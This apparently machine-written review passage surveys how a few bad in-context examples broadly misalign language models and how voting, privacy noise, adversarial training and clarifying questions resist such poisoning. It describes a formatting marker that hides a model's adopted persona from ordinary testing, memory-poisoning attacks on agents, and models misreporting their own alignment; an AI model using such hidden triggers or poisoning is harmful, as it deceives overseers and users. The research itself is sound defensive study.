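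Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and moral nihilism. On data held back from the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But the formula can't explain the results for the financial tips. Under the formula, more evidence should never make the character less likely, yet Gemini's rate fell from about 40% to 8% as the prompts grew, and Gemini refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the fall may be due to the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

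None of these experiments gives a breakdown point for unrelated questions. Every demonstration was bad in the prompts that caused misaligned answers, so the results only show what happens after an opponent has replaced the whole sample. The missing experiment would replace one of eight sound demonstrations with a reckless one and then ask about other subjects. On Bigelow and colleagues' account, the seven sound examples would count as evidence against the reckless character, so one replacement should seldom matter. This prediction is untested, and a similar one has already failed on the demonstrated task, where small models often follow a single wrong example against seven right ones.

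A mixed prompt can also hide most of the change from someone who tests the system with ordinary questions. Berczi and colleagues combined equal numbers of life facts and ordinary assistant answers, and put a formatting marker around only the life facts. The model took on the character almost every time a question had the marker, but stayed closer to its usual behavior when the marker was missing.

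### An inferred character or a conflict?

Researchers disagree about why a narrow set of examples affects answers beyond the demonstrated task. One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would give these answers and then answers everything in that character. Afonin and colleagues instead describe a conflict between following the context and following safety training, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would also explain much of what they saw, since a model that continues the pattern in its examples would produce harm only when that pattern is harmful.

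Harmless examples help to separate these accounts. Facts about somebody's birthplace or taste in music break no safety rule, so they do not conflict with safety training, yet they lowered Llama's alignment scores on other subjects. The idea that the model infers a character from the examples explains this result. It also explains why even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect on the model's character, since none of them points to a well-known person. However, the models often recognised that the user seemed to want them to play a part, and Berczi and colleagues accept that the effect is largely role-play, so inferring a character may itself be a way of following an implied instruction.

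The decline with longer financial prompts fits the conflict account better, because more examples of reckless advice are more likely to trigger the model's safety training. Repeating the test with many sets of examples, in prompts padded to the same length, would show whether the decline is real.

A more direct test would keep the bad advice but change the apparent character of its author. The prompt could explain that a careful teacher wrote the bad tips for students to criticise, then ask for more. If the model kept giving bad tips but answered other questions normally, the inferred character would be the better explanation. If its other answers were still misaligned, the conflict account would gain support. This would be the in-context version of the security-course experiment.

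There is evidence that a character plays a causal role in fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on prompts, using the open model gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction that marked the combination of bad content and an instruction to continue, but adding it didn't cause misaligned answers, and removing it reduced them no more reliably than removing control directions did.

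Prompted and fine-tuned models may therefore behave alike for different reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to measure whether a model internally represents a statement as true or false, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on bad advice raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Examples in a prompt changed what the model said about a character's beliefs but hardly changed how it represented them. However, the prompts contained biographical facts and no bad advice, so nobody has yet compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same material.

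Even fine-tuned models don't always describe themselves in a way that matches their behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad behaviour. Among the versions that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Asking a model whether its examples have changed it is therefore an unreliable check.

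## What raises the number of bad examples a specification can survive?

A specification is everything a person gives a system to show what they want, including examples, instructions and answers to questions. If the examples fit several possible goals, the person has to supply more evidence against the wrong ones. The system needs a better way of combining the examples if they already make the goal clear but it still follows a bad one.

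### Examples that separate the likely rules

More examples help only if they distinguish between the likely rules. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave two Qwen models tasks in which a hidden relation linked each input to the name of a sport or a person. For each task, they made one pool of ten examples that fit several relations and another of ten that pointed much more clearly to one. They used the same test questions for both pools. The table shows accuracy on the sports task.

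| Examples in the prompt | Ambiguous, 235 billion parameters | Separating, 235 billion | Ambiguous, 30 billion | Separating, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| 4 | 27% | 54% | 15% | 41% |
| 8 | 20% | 60% | 16% | 56% |

Two separating examples did better than eight ambiguous ones on both models. On the task with people's names, the two models scored 85% and 99% with eight separating examples, compared with 65% and 82% with eight ambiguous ones.

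A second experiment used arithmetic that wraps around at 17, where the evidence from each example could be measured exactly. The example "0 ? 0 = 0" fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it doesn't help identify the operator. An example on which the three operators give different answers multiplies the odds of the right one against each of the others by about 220 on average, even though 5% of the outputs are wrong. When only a quarter of the examples were of this kind, an exact Bayesian learner with eight examples still assigned 7.5% of the probability to the wrong operators. Most of that came from the one prompt in ten that contained no such examples. Small transformers trained on the task did much worse, with an error of 45%, which fell to 6% when every example distinguished the operators.

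Someone writing examples by hand can look for an unintended rule that also fits them all, then add an input on which the two rules give different outputs. If every message the landlord marked urgent mentions a leak, the system might learn "mentions water" instead of "could cause harm". These rules give different outputs for a smell of gas, a broken front-door lock and a query about the water bill. By the 2k + 1 rule, adding those three examples is enough for the system to choose the intended rule over the other even if one of the three is mislabelled.

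Software can also suggest the input. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming-by-example system that samples programs consistent with the user's examples, finds an input whose output is most uncertain across those programs, and asks the user for that output.

### Stating the rule in words

*Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) proves that no number of examples alone can rule out certain unwanted operations in a program, although users can easily exclude them by giving feedback on the code itself.

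In Bayesian terms, an instruction works like an unequal prior. If it makes the intended rule 100 times as probable as a rival, at an error rate of 10% it has about the same weight as two correct separating examples, enough to outweigh one wrong one.

A misleading instruction also has a fixed weight, but it counts against the intended rule, so enough good examples can outweigh it. With the same numbers, three correct separating examples turn odds of 100 to 1 against the intended rule into 7 to 1 in favour. Tong and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an idealised learner. They also tested Qwen models on addition problems written with a multiplication sign. The models' confidence in the right answer recovered with more examples when every example used the wrong sign, but stayed low and unstable when the sign varied from one example to the next. A person who uses an unusual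 term should therefore at least use it consistently.

*JEDI* (2026) describes a robot learner that reads an instruction and watches demonstrations of a task, such as moving objects in a certain order. When the instruction left the order open, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84% of simulated runs. When the instruction stated one order and the demonstrations showed the opposite, it followed the instruction in 79%. So when the instruction was correct, the robot usually got the order right even though every demonstration was wrong. The same preference would make a mistaken instruction hard to correct with demonstrations.

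Demonstrations are most useful where the words are vague. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), an AI agent completed 77% of 43 computer tasks without a demonstration and 91% with one organised into labelled steps. With a plain log of the same actions, it completed 86%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Demonstrations didn't help when the description was already precise. Words and actions can also each supply what the other leaves out. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person tells a robot to "stay away" without saying from what. A language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path, identifies the table as the thing being avoided, and adds it to the instruction.

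### Asking the person

When two rules remain almost equally likely, a system can ask which one is meant, but language models seldom do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions with more than one meaning. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases when told to answer them. *ClarEval* (2026) found a similar habit in programming agents, whose most common failure in single-turn tests was to assume a meaning silently, for instance that "clean up" a table means deleting the incomplete rows.

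More recent models still make assumptions by default. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. The table gives averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on factual questions.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Length in turns |
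|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 |
| Guidance refined on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 |

The accuracy of the final answers fell from 63% to 60% when the system asked more questions. But in this test, the simulated user noticed and corrected every wrong assumption. A landlord who never sees how the system sorted a message can't correct it, so a silent assumption would do more harm in practice.

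In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a language model write several candidate solutions, propose questions about them, and choose the question whose answers split the candidates most evenly. This worked better than having the model generate a question directly.

The question must also be easy to answer. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, give the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She is smiling and blonde in the one picture she edits, so her edit also fits the rules "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Their tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of Alice with two other people, one smiling but not blonde and the other blonde but not smiling, and asks who should stay visible. Each of the three rules gives a different answer.

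In tests on tables, data files and images, Socrates found the intended program every time, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the tasks. People answered its questions 38% more accurately than they labelled examples. But Socrates discards every program that contradicts an answer, and Kobalczyk and colleagues' model doesn't account for wrong answers, so a single wrong answer can mislead either method.

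### Letting groups of examples vote

Better examples may not be enough for a model that follows one wrong operator over seven right ones. Masking the attention heads involved recovered only a little accuracy. Another approach is to split the examples into separate groups, put each group in its own prompt with the same query, and take the most common answer. This keeps a bad example out of all but one prompt. In 2021, Levine and Feizi used this idea to protect trained classifiers from poisoned data.

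Each example belongs to only one group, so one bad example can change at most one vote. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. An opponent does the most damage by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up. After r such changes, the leader has v₁ − r votes and the runner-up has v₂ + r. The leader is still ahead if

v₁ − r > v₂ + r, or 2r < v₁ − v₂.

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is

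r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2⌋.

This number is a certificate, a guarantee that changing r or fewer groups cannot alter the result. A 6 to 1 vote survives two changed groups, because the worst result is 4 to 3. A 3 to 0 vote survives one, and a 2 to 1 vote survives none. The formula counts a tie as a loss. If the leader wins ties, a lead of two votes also survives one change. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes the tie-break in its certificate and applies the method to generated text by treating each token as a separate vote.

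With a handful of examples, the groups are either few or very small. The table shows the best case for eight examples, in which all the groups agree.

| Split of eight examples | Bad examples the vote is certain to survive |
|---|---|
| 2 groups of four | 0 |
| 3 groups of two or three | 1 |
| 4 groups of two | 1 |
| 8 groups of one | 3 |

Surviving even one bad example requires at least three groups, so each group can have at most two or three examples unless the person writes more. A group that small may not identify the task. On the sports task, the larger Qwen model answered 60% of the questions correctly with eight separating examples but only 42% with two. Voting may recover some of that accuracy if the groups make different mistakes, because scattered wrong answers seldom form a majority. But if every group's examples leave the goal ambiguous in the same way, the groups may agree on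 the wrong rule, and the certificate will still be high because it guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

When the votes are written replies, the program needs to compare what they mean, not just their wording. Three groups that agree on what to tell a tenant will probably word it in three ways, so a program that counts identical texts would find no agreement. *SMSR* (2026) reports how attackers can exploit this when they plant false facts in an AI agent's memory. The poisoned runs repeat the same false claim, while the clean runs word their answers in many different ways, so a poisoned minority can win. In one set of 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the program compared exact wording and 13% when it compared meanings. Over 450 trials, the success rate when comparing meanings was 38%, still far below 93%.

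### How well voting worked on spreadsheet tasks

Si and Zhang adapted group voting to programs that process text. Their system writes one program for each group of examples, runs all the programs on the same inputs, and counts programs with identical outputs as votes for the same answer. It then returns the simplest program from the largest set with matching outputs.

The certificate depends on the groups being separate. Si and Zhang's system fixes its list of words and formats before it divides the examples. If it drew new words and formats from the altered examples, a single bad example could add an option to every group's list and change several votes at once.

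Three groups gave the following results, all with an attacker who knew how the system had divided the examples.

| Tasks | Outputs changed | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 | 1 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Margin 2 | 2 of 6 | 0% | 0% |
| SyGuS | 2 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

The full recovery at margin 1 was observed but not guaranteed. The winner typically led by a single group, so the certificate was zero. The attacker searched for a change that would defeat the vote and didn't find one. The recovery doesn't contradict the ambiguity bound, because the voting system preferred the intended rule. When Si and Zhang built tasks where the system preferred the rival, voting scored zero, as did a method that ignores the worst-fitting example.

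On SyGuS, each of the three groups contained one example, so an attacker who changed two examples controlled two of the three votes. Assigning examples to groups at random and hiding the assignment made no difference, because any two groups formed a majority.

On Playgol, the collection closest to ordinary tasks, voting brought no overall benefit. Average accuracy under attack was 92% with voting, but without voting the attack misled the system on only 8 of the 141 tasks, leaving about 94% unharmed. Voting probably did not help because each task had three examples, and a program written from one example is often wrong even when that example is correct.

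Overlapping groups avoid this shortage but lose the protection. In a leave-one-out vote, each group contains every example except one. With three examples, a bad example is in two of the three groups and can control the majority. On the SyGuS tasks with one changed output, this method scored 13%, while the system without a vote scored 99%.

Si and Zhang suggest treating a close vote as a warning that the examples don't determine the task. A system could combine the two kinds of remedy by acting on a 6 to 1 vote and asking the person about a 2 to 1 vote.

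### Limiting the effect of every example

Differential privacy offers a different kind of limit. Its purpose is to stop an outsider from working out whether a particular person's record is in a dataset. To achieve this, a randomised method M must give nearly the same distribution of answers when any one record changes. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of answers E,

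Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stricter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The same inequality limits how much a bad example can raise the chance of a wrong answer. If that chance is 1% with correct examples and ε is 1, changing one example can raise it to at most 2.7%, ignoring δ. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives limits of 7% for two changes, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five changes the limit exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection.

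Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei connected this idea with robust statistics in 2009. If no single observation can move an estimate far, a little random noise is enough to hide any one observation. Robust estimators such as the median are therefore good starting points for private ones. Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release procedure proposes a limit on how much one record could change the result, tests whether the actual data stay within that limit, and gives an answer only if they do. The test also needs noise, because its outcome could reveal something about a record.

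*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this procedure to votes. No single change can overturn a lead of more than two votes, and the voting certificate gives the same threshold for r = 1.

For classification, Wu and colleagues add random noise to the vote counts, then report the answer with the highest total. They tested GPT-3 Babbage, an early OpenAI model, with ten groups of four examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

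| Task | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | Vote without noise | One prompt of four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| News topics | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| Question types | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

On news topics, the vote with the strictest privacy setting scored almost seven points lower than the same vote without noise. It still beat a single prompt, because combining ten groups raised the score by more than the noise lowered it.

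Those groups came from a collection of 8,000 examples, and sampling from such a large collection reduces the noise that privacy requires. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, chose the examples most similar to each query instead of sampling at random. For ε = 0.5, they needed noise with a standard deviation of about 10 on each count, as large as the total number of votes. That much noise would reverse even a 10 to 0 vote between two answers about 24% of the time.

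A person with eight examples could form only two groups of four. The same noise would reverse a 2 to 0 vote 44% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The noise has to be large enough to hide one vote however many votes there are, so it distorts the result most when the sample is small. Long answers are also harder to protect. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods protect each token separately, so the privacy loss grows with the length of the text.

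### Training a learner to expect false feedback

A learner can also become more robust through practice. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied a transformer that repeatedly chooses among five options with different average rewards. It must work out which option is best from the earlier choices and the rewards it saw, which are listed in its prompt. An attacker falsifies the reward on 40% of the steps.

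The researchers trained the transformer and a population of attackers together. The attackers learned to reduce the true reward, and the transformer learned to name the best option from the falsified record. The table gives the regret over 500 steps, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. The first column uses attackers trained against the robust transformer. Thompson sampling is a standard method for such problems. The trimmed-mean method discards the highest and lowest rewards recorded for each option.

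| Learner | Under attack | Random false rewards | No false rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without this training | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Trimmed-mean method | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The training cut the loss under attack by more than half but made the learner slightly worse when the rewards weren't falsified. It didn't help against randomly chosen distortions, where the trimmed-mean method did best. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the trained network has learned which tasks and kinds of falsification are likely, and corrects its conclusions accordingly.

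That knowledge may not carry over to a different opponent. Against attackers that adapted to the learner's behaviour during the 500 steps, regret rose to 88. Training on adaptive attackers reduced it to 37 but raised the regret with honest rewards to 21. The method also needs someone to supply the correct action during training. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. A record of 500 steps also gives a learner far more chances to spot a false reward than a prompt with eight examples. The result therefore shows that such training can work, but not that it would work with only a handful of examples.

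### Paying for robustness with more examples

Robust methods usually need more data when nothing is wrong. If n observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the variance of their mean is σ²/n. In a large sample, the variance of the median is the square of its influence, 1/(2f), divided by n, where f is the density at the centre. For a normal distribution f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance is

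1/(4nf²) = (π/2) · σ²/n.

Since π/2 is about 1.57, the median of about 157 observations is as precise as the mean of 100 observations. The ratio is smaller in small samples, about 1.35 for three observations and 1.43 for five, so the median of the manager's five replies is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 replies.

That is a small drawback when a single pasted contract can move the mean from 5 sentences to 14. Some compromises have an even smaller one. Huber's 1964 estimator, for example, treats ordinary observations as the mean does but limits the pull of distant ones. With the usual setting, it needs only about 5% more data than the mean in large samples. Voting can require many more examples, because each group has to learn the whole task from its own share.

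### Losing the exception someone wanted to teach

A correct example can look like a mistake if it is the only one of its kind. Suppose a finance manager uses eight past decisions to teach a system to handle expense claims. Seven are approvals of train tickets, hotel rooms and lunches, and the eighth is the refusal of a $60 gift card. If the system treats that refusal as a mistake, it may approve the next gift card an employee claims for.

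If each decision forms its own group, seven groups contain an approval and one contains a refusal. The vote is probably 7 to 1 for approval, and the certificate shows that changing two more examples couldn't reverse it. If the manager included the refusal because company policy forbids gift cards, the certified result ignores the most important lesson in the set.

Only the refusal helps distinguish the rule "approve everything" from "approve everything except gift cards", because both rules predict the other seven examples equally well. Suppose the exception seemed 20 times less probable than no exception before the refusal. If the manager makes mistakes in 1% of decisions, then by Bayes' rule the refusal multiplies the odds of the exception by 99, to about 5 to 1 in favour. If the manager makes mistakes in 10% of decisions, the refusal multiplies the odds by only 9, which leaves them at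 about 2 to 1 against.

A system can also check whether the odd case differs from the others in a way that could explain the decision. A difference alone proves little, because almost every claim is unique in some respect, such as the day it arrived. But companies often restrict gift cards and seldom refuse claims because of the day of the week, so a language model's general knowledge gives an explanation based on gift cards a much higher prior than one based on the day.

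If the refused claim had been for a $30 taxi fare, and two of the approved claims were also for $30 taxi fares, the refusal would more likely be a mistake. Even then, the claim could have been refused for a reason the examples don't show, such as a missing receipt.

How the manager chose the examples also matters. A manager who writes eight cases to explain a policy probably includes a refusal on purpose, while one who exports last week's decisions may include a slip without noticing. Gulwani's spreadsheet tool used a related test when it prompted the user about "Kimberley, J." after finding no condition that distinguished that row.

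When the tool finds a condition that separates two conflicting examples, it can keep both. Si and Zhang describe a method by Raza and Gulwani that lets separate branches of a program cover different kinds of cases. In the expense system, one branch would refuse gift cards and the other would approve everything else. But every mistake can also become its own branch, so a new branch should be narrow, and the system should check it with the person the first time it applies.

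Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. At an error rate of 10%, the probability that the gift-card exception is real is about 31%. If a wrong approval costs $60 and a question takes $2 of the manager's time, approving the claim without asking has an expected cost of about $19, so asking is much cheaper even though the refusal was probably a mistake.

The manager can also teach the exception more securely by including three refused gift cards, each next to an approved purchase of the same price. These pairs would show that the type of purchase matters and the amount doesn't. If the system uses three groups, each needs its own gift card, or the groups without one will outvote the group with one. The manager should group the cases by what the employee bought and fix the groups before anyone enters the decisions. Otherwise one wrong decision could move other examples between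 groups and change more than one vote.
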